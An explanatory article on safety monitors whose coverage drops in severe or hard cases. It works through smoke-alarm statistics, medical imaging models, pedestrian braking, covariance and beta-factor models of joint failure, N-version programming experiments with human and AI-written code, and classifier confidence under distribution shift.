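# Safety monitors whose reliability drops exactly when they are most needed

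## What a safety monitor is and how its reliability is measured

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system and raises an alarm, or intervenes, when its readings indicate danger. Smoke alarms, stall warnings in aircraft, automatic brakes in cars and filters that screen requests to a chatbot are all safety monitors. A hazard is a state of the monitored system that leads to harm unless something intervenes. A demand is a single input or situation that the system has to handle, such as a landing or a user's question.

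Engineers add monitors because they cannot remove every fault in advance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues that cars and drones that steer by camera need a monitor to catch the vision model's errors while the vehicle is moving. The model learns from examples instead of a written specification, nobody can test it on every scene it will meet, and it can be wrong with high confidence.

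The protection a monitor gives depends on when it fails as well as how often. For example, a smoke alarm that runs on mains electricity and has no battery works every time the owner presses the test button. But if a fire starts in the wiring and cuts the power, the alarm will not sound. The button tests cannot reveal this problem because the power is on during all of them.

*Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) reports that mains-wired alarms, with or without a backup battery, operated in 94% of the reported home fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for alarms that ran on batteries alone. A power failure, shut-off or disconnection accounted for 43% of failures among alarms with mains power only, and 20% among those with a backup battery. These figures do not isolate fires that cut the power, because the same category includes alarms that occupants disconnected.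 Still, mains-wired alarms are the type exposed to a fire cutting their power, even though they operate more often on average.

### Coverage, misses and false alarms

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) describes a "checker", a monitor that inspects a program's output, and lists four possible outcomes for each demand on the program. The program may work without being flagged, work but be flagged anyway, fail and be flagged, or fail without being flagged.

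Coverage is the probability that the monitor detects a hazard, given that one has arisen. It is called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning. A miss is a hazard that the monitor responds to too late or not at all, so the probability of a miss is one minus the coverage. A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no hazard.

Designers can usually increase a monitor's coverage by making it more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms, which can in turn lead to misses. In a 2010 survey that Ahrens cites, 73% of the people whose smoke alarm had sounded in the past year blamed cooking, and none blamed a fire. People who tire of such alarms often disconnect the power source.

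### What an average score leaves out

The invented counts below compare two monitors on the same 10,000 demands, of which 100 are hazards.

| | Number of demands | Alarms from monitor A | Alarms from monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9,900 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild hazard | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Severe hazard | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| **Accuracy** | | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| **Coverage of all hazards** | | 90% | 90% |
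| **Coverage of severe hazards** | | 20% | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of demands on which the monitor is right, does not distinguish A from B. It is also a poor measure when hazards are rare. A monitor that never sounded an alarm would score 99.0% here, higher than both A and B.

Researchers often prefer the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most monitors produce a score and sound when the score passes a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold, and the rarity of hazards does not inflate it. It is still an average over hazards, however. With 90 mild hazards and 10 severe ones, measured against the same safe cases,

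AUROC (all) = 0.9 × AUROC (mild) + 0.1 × AUROC (severe).

If the scores show only which side of the threshold each case falls on, monitor A has an AUROC of 0.98 on mild hazards and 0.59 on severe ones, the latter not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both monitors have an overall AUROC of 0.94.

Something close to monitor A has existed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUROC was 0.87, but this mostly reflected its performance on patients who had already been treated. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the untreated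 cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

Other models and data may not show the same gap. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on a newer model's image features, using the same public collection of X-rays. The classifier scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, the drain labels were unreliable. A program had assigned the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five images, three labeled "no drain" did contain one.

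AUROC also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence scores are calibrated. A confidence score is a number a model gives for how likely its own answer is to be right. Scores are calibrated when they match the observed share of right answers, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are correct. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. Pedersen and colleagues found respectable AUROCs alongside overconfident predictions in practice.

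Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, report a more extreme case. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, whether X-rays showed a collapsed lung, which half of them did. The model's average confidence was 97.6%, but it was right 50.0% of the time. A monitor that called a doctor only when confidence was low would have had little information to act on.

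All of these measures apply to the demands in a particular test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of fog, failing sensors, and a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures that is then used on people in winter coats. Shift is not necessarily dangerous, and familiar inputs can be dangerous too, but shift can make an old coverage figure worthless. Popov and Strigini show that if the mix of demands or faults changes, the coverage of an unchanged checker can in principle move to any value between 0 and 1. They add that coverage is undefined until someone specifies the system, or population of systems, being checked.

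### Coupled failure

A monitor shows coupled failure if C(s), its coverage of hazards of severity s, falls as s rises, or if its coverage is lower on demands where the system is more likely to fail. The second kind of dependence enters the formula for joint failure as a covariance. A monitor can meet one condition without the other, because a system may fail often in ways that do little harm.

Severity here has to mean the harm that would follow if nothing intervened, because the harm that actually followed depends partly on whether the monitor worked. When American fires were large enough to trigger the smoke alarms present, the alarms operated 88% of the time, but the fires in which they operated accounted for only 71% of the deaths. A silent alarm itself makes death more likely, so some gap of this kind would appear even if alarms failed purely at random. The gap alone therefore doesn't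 show that alarms fail more often in more severe fires.

Three other problems resemble coupled failure, and one is a monitor that is weak in all conditions. In Ahrens's data, missing, disconnected or dead batteries explain 83% of the failures of battery-only smoke alarms, and a dead battery disables an alarm in small and large fires alike. Such an alarm may be poor, but its average coverage accurately reflects the protection it gives.

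Rarity makes coverage of severe hazards hard to estimate, since there are only ten cases, and it means that a bad result on them barely changes the average. It does not by itself make a monitor worse. Severe hazards are equally rare for monitors A and B in the table, but only A does poorly on them. Many detectors do better as severity increases. For example, a hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined found 90.0% of subtle fractures and 99.6% of severely displaced ones.

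MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), the official statistics for England, counts alarms that sound to no effect separately from alarms that did not operate. In the year to March 2026, an alarm was present but did not operate in 19% of dwelling fires. In another 10%, it operated but did not raise the alarm, for example because nobody was in earshot or the occupants did not respond. In these cases the monitor detected the hazard, and the failure came afterwards. Such failures affect coverage only if people who are used to ignoring an alarm go on to disable it.

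### Three routes to coupling

The hazard can disable the monitor, as when a fire cuts the power to the alarm. The English fire statistics list "system damaged by fire" as a reason for alarms failing to operate, but include it in an "other" category that also covers unknown causes. That category accounts for 24% of failures in all dwelling fires and 39% in those with casualties. Smoke not reaching the detector, the most common reason overall, falls from 49% to 8.7%. Because "other" includes unknown causes, its rise only suggests that fire damage is a more common reason in fires with casualties, but the mix of causes clearly differs.

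A single cause can also disable the system and the monitor together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Darkness, for example, can impair both a driver and a camera that watches the road for the driver. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes the institute's study of nearly 1,500 crashes. Cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. In daylight, the odds of a crash were 32% lower, but there was no difference on unlit roads at night or on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night. Crash rates depend on the driver as well as the brakes, so they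 measure coverage only indirectly, but the pattern is what coupling would produce.

The institute also tested eight small SUVs on a dark track. The only one that relied on radar alone did as well in the dark as in daylight, because radar needs no light. It was also the worst of the eight in daylight, so anyone choosing by the daytime score would have rejected the one monitor that darkness did not affect. Engineering can weaken this kind of coupling, however. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, braking systems avoided no night-time impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

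The remaining route lowers the monitor's reliability without anything breaking. People deal with the hazards they can see, which leaves the failures the monitor cannot detect. The chest X-ray model is an example. Doctors put drainage tubes into the collapsed lungs they find, so the patients still in danger lack the tube, the cue that helped the model most. The same can happen in software. Popov and Strigini point out that a programmer who repairs a bug whose failures the checker used to catch may introduce another that the checker cannot detect. The program may then fail less often overall but have more undetected failures.

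### Two borderline cases

The Epic sepsis model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Over the whole stay, its AUROC was 0.87 and coverage was 79%. These fell to 0.62 and 38% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 and 20% when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun testing for sepsis or treating it. A later meta-analysis of outside evaluations, which TechTarget reported in April 2026, found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the model.

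These figures show that the monitor is weak, but its worse performance before clinicians have noticed anything does not establish coupled failure. An alarm that comes after treatment has started is too late and should count as a miss, so coverage was 20% all along, and the 79% figure wrongly counted late alarms as detections. Evidence of coupling would be even lower coverage among patients whose sepsis clinicians were slow to recognise or missed. Kamran and colleagues say that such patients are difficult to identify from past records. Coupling remains plausible because models of this kind can draw on clinicians' own orders.

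The other case is the model that was 97.6% confident. Kale and Bajwa tested it on a second collection of X-rays in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. It missed all 432, including the 144 largest. Its coverage was zero at every lesion size, so it did not fall as lesions got larger. MedGemma-4B, a medical model they tested on the same images, had 40% coverage on the smallest third and 55% on the largest, which is the reverse of coupling if size is a fair stand-in for severity.

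The failing model missed every collapsed lung, so its coverage does not vary within that class. Across all seven chest conditions in the main test, it is less clear whether coverage falls as severity rises. The model found 40% of infiltrations (hazy patches in the lung) and 29% of enlarged hearts. An untreated collapsed lung can kill within hours, and if it is ranked as the most severe condition, coverage drops to zero where the danger is greatest. But coverage is also zero for fluid around the lung and close to zero for nodules, so the ranking of the other conditions determines whether there is a trend or one blind spot among several. The definition can be applied only after somebody has fixed the class of hazards and the scale of severity, and a person who chooses them after seeing the misses can make almost any uneven monitor look coupled.

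## How dependence between monitor and system changes the risk

If a system fails on 1% of demands and its monitor misses 6% of those failures, an undetected failure occurs on 0.06% of demands. Multiplying the two rates can be badly wrong if the 6% is instead an average over all demands, or comes from tests on another system, because the monitor may do worse on the demands where this system fails. The size of the error is a covariance, a measure of how much the system's chance of failing and the monitor's chance of missing a failure rise and fall together across demands.

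### The covariance formula

Let f(x) be the chance that the system fails on demand x, and m(x) the chance that the monitor would miss a failure there. The chance of an undetected failure on that demand is f(x)m(x). Averaging over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, gives E[f(x)m(x)], where E stands for the average. The covariance of f and m is by definition E[fm] − E[f]E[m], so

P(undetected failure) = E[f(x)m(x)] = E[f]E[m] + Cov(f, m).

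The first term comes from simple multiplication. The second term is positive if the monitor tends to miss more where the system fails more, which is one of the two forms of coupled failure, and zero if either f or m is the same on every demand.

Suppose 90% of demands are easy, and the system fails on 0.1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it fails on 10% of those. It therefore fails 10,900 times in a million demands. The table compares three invented monitors with the same average miss rate.

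| Monitor | Misses, easy demands | Misses, hard demands | Average over demands | Undetected failures per million demands | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on hard demands | 1% | 50% | 5.9% | 5,009 | 54% |
| Equally good on all | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 643 | 94% |
| Better on hard demands | 6.4% | 1% | 5.9% | 158 | 99% |

With the first monitor, the probability of an undetected failure is 0.0050. Assuming independence would give 0.00064, about an eighth of the true figure, and coverage of 94% instead of 54%.

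Popov and Strigini warn about a common procedure in which testers divide the demands into classes, measure coverage in each class, and average the results, weighting each class by how common it is. This gives 94% for the first monitor. The correct weight is the class's share of the failures, and 92% of the failures here are on hard demands. Because the covariance can be positive or negative, the procedure doesn't give a reliable upper or lower bound either.

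The formula also shows that the first monitor would benefit most from fewer misses on hard demands. If its designers eliminated every miss on easy demands, its average miss rate would fall from 5.9% to 5%, but 5,000 of the 5,009 undetected failures would remain. Halving the misses on hard demands would remove about half of the undetected failures. These counts treat all failures as equally harmful. Expected harm is E[f(x)m(x)h(x)], where h(x) is the harm from an undetected failure on demand x. It grows further if failures on hard demands are also more harmful.

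### Correlation between two errors

Often nobody knows f(x) and m(x), but there is a record of when each of two checkers was right or wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version of the formula for this case. Two models judge the same false claims, and each makes an error when it accepts one. Let p1 and p2 be their error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The covariance of two yes-or-no quantities is ρ times the product of their standard deviations, and a yes-or-no quantity with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore

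P(both wrong) = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2)).

When both models accept the same false claim, neither raises an objection. This is false agreement.

The error rates alone limit how large or small the overlap can be. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p1, p2).

The share of claims that two checkers both get wrong cannot exceed the better checker's error rate. It has to be above zero only when their error rates add up to more than 100%. Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both checkers are wrong on 0.5% of claims, and the weaker checker would expose 90% of the better one's errors by disagreeing. If the weaker checker is wrong on every claim the better one gets wrong, the overlap reaches its maximum of 5% and disagreement would expose none of the better one's errors.

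Even a correlation that looks weak can greatly increase the joint error rate. With the same two error rates, a ρ of 0.2 gives a joint error rate of 1.8%, more than three times the independent figure. The first monitor in the table has a correlation of about 0.18 with its system. The relative increase is larger when errors are rare, because p1p2 shrinks faster than the correlation term as error rates fall.

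Lower correlation isn't always better. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more diverse checker may also be less accurate. Suppose the first checker is wrong 10% of the time. If the second is wrong 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, both are wrong together about 1.2% of the time. If the second checker's errors are instead independent of the first's but occur 15% of the time, that figure rises to 1.5%.

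### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failure with a single number. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable both components at once, such as a flood or a faulty calibration. The remaining failures strike each component independently. For two components that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)².

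If p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is about 50 times the one in a million expected if the failures were independent, and shared causes account for 98% of it.

Adding more components helps little if they are exposed to the same shared causes. With a third component, the estimate that assumes independence falls to one in a billion, but the actual probability that all three fail stays at about 0.00005. With two components, making each ten times more reliable without changing β reduces joint failures tenfold, whereas it would reduce them a hundredfold if failures were independent. For two equally reliable components that rarely fail, β is approximately equal to the correlation ρ.

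To use the model, someone has to estimate β from records of joint failures or from judgement, and a new design has no such records. The basic version also assumes that the two components are equally reliable, which a system and its monitor usually are not. A single β covers all conditions, so the model cannot represent a pair that works well in daylight but fails together in the dark.

### Why separately written programs fail together

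Much of the theory of dependent failure comes from N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and the system combines the programs' outputs, usually by majority vote. In the simplest arrangement, two programs monitor a nuclear plant and either can shut it down. Protection fails only if both programs fail on the same demand.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Imagine all the programs that a team might write to a given specification, some more likely than others. The difficulty of a demand, θ(x), is the chance that a program drawn at random from this population fails on it. If two teams work without any contact, their programs are two independent draws, so the chance that both fail on demand x is θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, this is

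P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between demands, is positive unless every demand is equally difficult. So even teams that work in isolation should expect their programs to fail together more often than independence predicts, because some demands are hard for everyone.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with five possible demands and four possible programs. A random program fails on a random demand with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0000336, but the true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. The first program's failure is strong evidence that the demand is hard, so it raises the chance that the second program also fails from 0.58% to 64%. In the beta-factor model, β would be about 0.64.

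Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, so that

P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance formula applies to a monitor, with the system in place of A and the monitor in place of B. The covariance can be negative because the demands that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of demand. Method A's programs fail on 10% of the first kind and none of the second, and method B's do the reverse. Each fails on 5% of demands overall, so independence predicts joint failure on 0.25% of them, but the two never fail together. The car that braked by radar alone showed part of this pattern, since it was the worst of its group in daylight but performed no worse in the dark.

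Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The one example they cite comes from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They also note that if method B is much less reliable than method A, a diverse pair with one program from each may fail more often than two programs from A.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

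*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

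The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the figures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

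In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching does not easily explain the overlap. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

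Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures. They attribute this to special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. Eckhardt and Lee's model makes a similar assumption. Finding no identical bugs in two programs therefore does not show that they fail independently.

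In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs deciding by majority still failed less often on average than single programs (0.004% of cases compared with 0.07%), although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson stressed that their conclusion applied to this one program, and that a system of several versions might still be reliable enough.

### The criticisms and the reply

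Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them one by one.

The critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. They pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one identical pair turned up among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting shared faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because one shared fault can cause many joint failures and different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. A NASA study whose team included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 programs developed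 with a method closely related to UCLA's, and also rejected it.

The critics also objected to the quality of the programs, calling the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases were used only to decide which programs entered the experiment. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was also much lower than the 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the comparison may be unfair because the UCLA tests may have concentrated on difficult cases.

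The critics also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and Knight and Leveson's was six, which they took as a sign that the smaller task left less room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document left programmers fewer choices because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. This is plausible, but the two sides had no agreed measure of diversity. These experiments also cannot show how professional programmers would have done, since they all used students.

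A former student of Avizienis objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson reply that a system without a correct majority has still failed, and that voting separately on each of the 241 outputs gave identical results. This is a good answer for a voting system that has to keep running, but the objection matters more for a safety monitor. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever two answers disagree, even if both are wrong, so a count of all joint failures can overstate the danger.

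### Repetitions with AI-written programs

Hiring 27 programmers to solve the same problem is expensive, but AI systems can now write the programs cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, the same number of acceptance tests and another million random cases. The study used 23 language models in five coding tools and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

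More than half of these programs (27) never failed on the million cases. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 cases, while independence would predict 115. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the predicted overlap, so the ratio understates how similar the other failing programs were. The programs in Pascal alone had 419 joint failures, while independence would predict about three.

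Many of the programs, including ones from different tools and in different languages, made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, where the reference program followed a different interpretation.

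Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting with all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Voting removed the failures unique to one program, including nearly all of the worst program's failures, but it could not remove failures on cases that many programs got wrong.

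A broader study suggests that this is not limited to one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Majority votes among three or five programs delivered only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

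The same researchers analyzed ordinary inputs separately from edge cases, such as the largest permitted values. Their score for overlapping failures was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Coupling would cause such a rise, but the score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases, so the comparison overstates the difference.

Researchers have also found negative covariance, though rarely. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs by 14 language models with older human programs from a contest website. On one arithmetic problem, 3,725 of the 5,000 tests were hard for the human programs, which failed them about 43% of the time, while programs by commercial models failed them about 2.5% of the time. For some groups of programs on this problem, a human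 program and an AI program failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. The researchers warn that results at such low failure rates can depend on a single remaining type of fault. When they paired AI programs at random with one another, the programs still failed together more often than independent programs would.

These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. A lower failure rate reduces the number of joint failures, but it doesn't make the remaining failures independent.

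### Does a simple checker make different errors?

Programs written to the same specification are an unfavourable case, since all of them have to solve the same problem. A monitor usually has a different job, which is to judge a result instead of producing it. Many engineers therefore expect it to fail in different ways. Popov and Strigini trace an influential version of this argument to a 1997 paper by Wasserman and Blum, who expected "few correlated errors" between a program and a simple checker. The reasoning can be set out in steps:

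1. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding the factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but multiplying them together to check them is quick.
2. A simpler program is easier to write correctly, so the checker will contain fewer faults.
3. If the checker is much simpler than the program, it must be doing something essentially different.
4. People who write essentially different programs make different mistakes.
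5. Different mistakes cause failures on different demands.
6. The checker will therefore catch most of the program's failures, and its misses will be largely unrelated to them.

The first two steps are plausible for many tasks, but they concern only the checker's average miss rate, E[m], not the covariance. The fifth step is the weakest, because Brilliant and colleagues found that different mistakes can make programs fail on the same inputs. Their programs were all written to solve the same problem, however, so the finding counts less against a checker with a different task.

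Popov and Strigini argue that because a checker receives both the demand and the system's output, the system determines part of the checker's input. Even a checker with no faults of its own can therefore have high coverage of one system and low coverage of another.

One example is a program that calculates the sine of x for small positive values of x. A simple checker could raise an alarm whenever the output is above 1 or clearly above x, since the sine is never that large. If a bug makes the program always return 2, the checker catches every failure, so its coverage is 100%. If a different bug makes the program always return 0, the output is wrong for almost every x, but the checker never raises an alarm, so its coverage is zero. The checker works as its designers intended in both cases. It misses failures because its specification has a gap, and the system's bug determines how often failures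 fall into that gap.

The argument from simplicity is strongest for what Popov and Strigini call a complete checker, one whose specification covers every possible wrong output. If a calculation can be reversed, for example, a checker can work backwards from the output and compare the result with the original input. Such a checker misses a failure only if it contains a fault itself. But for many tasks, such as reading a chest X-ray, nobody knows how to write a complete check.

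A checker may well be cheaper and more effective than a second version of the program, and Popov and Strigini do not argue against using one. But a developer who replaces the program has to measure the checker's coverage again, even if the checker is flawless. The developer can estimate coverage by planting artificial faults in the new program, but only if the checker would catch them about as often as the real ones.

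## Confidence scores when the data change

The simplest safety monitor for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, is the classifier's own confidence score. The system acts on high-confidence answers and passes the others to a person or a backup. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, express this rule with a threshold τ: accept the answer if its score is at least τ, and abstain otherwise. If τ is 90%, a miss is a wrong answer with a confidence of 90% or more.

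A confidence score comes from the same calculation as the answer it is supposed to check, so one error can affect both, whereas a separately written checker can fail independently of the model.

### How a classifier computes its confidence

A neural network turns an input into features, which are numbers that respond to patterns such as edges or phrases. Its last layer adds up the features with a different set of weights for each class, giving each class a raw score z. The softmax function converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

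p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))].

The class with the largest p is the answer, and that p is the usual confidence score. Suppose the raw scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence in "cat" is 54.6/64.7, or 84%. The confidence depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change it, but doubling them widens the gaps and raises it to 98%.

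Low confidence catches errors that occur when the features point to two classes at once, because the gap is then small and the score drops. But the formula doesn't measure whether the features suit the input. A misleading feature raises the raw score of a wrong class, which changes the answer and increases the confidence in it. For example, a model that recognised collapsed lungs only by their chest drains would be confident that an untreated patient was healthy. The chance of failure and the chance of a miss in the covariance formula then rise together, because both depend on the same features.

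### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect confidence to fade as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for a common type of network it eventually does the opposite. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The proof multiplies an input by a growing factor α:

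1. Each ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it. While the pattern of open and blocked units stays the same, the raw scores are linear functions of the input. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, and the network is linear within each.
2. As α grows, the input moves along a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
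3. In that last region every raw score has the form aα + b. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit.
4. The softmax function turns an unlimited gap into a confidence that approaches 100%.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their raw scores in the last region is 0.5α − 1. The confidence is 50% when α is 2, 73% when it is 4, 95% when it is 8 and 99.9% when it is 16. The network has learned nothing about these inputs, and its confidence rises only because the gap keeps growing linearly with α. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all raw scores by a constant T, only delays this rise. With T = 2, the confidence reaches 99.9% when α is 30.

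Hein and colleagues also tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. The theorem does not directly apply to pictures, because brightness has a maximum and the multiplied values exceed it. But when the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. The theorem does not cover language models, which contain other operations.

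Real images from the wrong source gave a milder result. The network trained on ten kinds of object classified 91% of its own test images correctly, with an average confidence of 94.9%. On images of house numbers, where none of its possible answers was correct, its average confidence was still 80.0%.

Hein and colleagues reduced the network's confidence on some unfamiliar inputs by also training it to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on noise. Confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. However, it stayed at 76.4% on photographs of other kinds of object, which were the unfamiliar inputs that most resembled the training data.

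### Two ways for a score to fail

A score can lose its calibration, so that 90% no longer means nine right answers in ten. It can also stop ranking right answers above wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that either property can hold without the other. The table applies the 90% rule to three invented sets of 1,000 answers, each with 800 right. The AUROC here compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts ties as half.

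| | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer | AUROC | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only calibration lost | 99% | 95% | 1.0 | 800 | 200 |
| Only ranking lost | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both lost | 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 800 | 200 |

When only calibration fails, the rule accepts every wrong answer, although a threshold of 97% would reject them all. To find that threshold, somebody has to check a sample of answers from the new conditions. When only ranking fails, the rule is safe but useless, and no other threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones. When both fail, the rule accepts everything, and changing the threshold does not help.

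*A Call to Reflect* argues that confidence scores need only rank answers correctly for a cut-off to work, because an engineer can use test data to choose a cut-off at which, say, at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. This works as long as new scores fall in the same range as the old ones. A change in the data can move all the scores without changing their order, and then the 5% limit no longer holds. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth of answers avoids this problem, but it still rejects only a fifth when half the answers are wrong.

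Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and then attempt them. On the 87 valid problems, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The forecasts were poorly calibrated, but they still ranked solved problems above unsolved ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved about 5% of the problems it had rated below 70%, 18% of those rated 70–79%, and three of the eight rated 80–89%. These rates are rough because there were only nine successes. The forecasts could still help a mathematician decide what to try first, but using them as a threshold would be dangerous, since the one problem rated 90% remained unsolved.

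### Image classifiers under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues established the problem for image classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on two collections of photographs, then tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also tested models for text, online advertising and genetics. As the damage to the photographs increased, accuracy fell and calibration worsened, whichever method they used to compute confidence.

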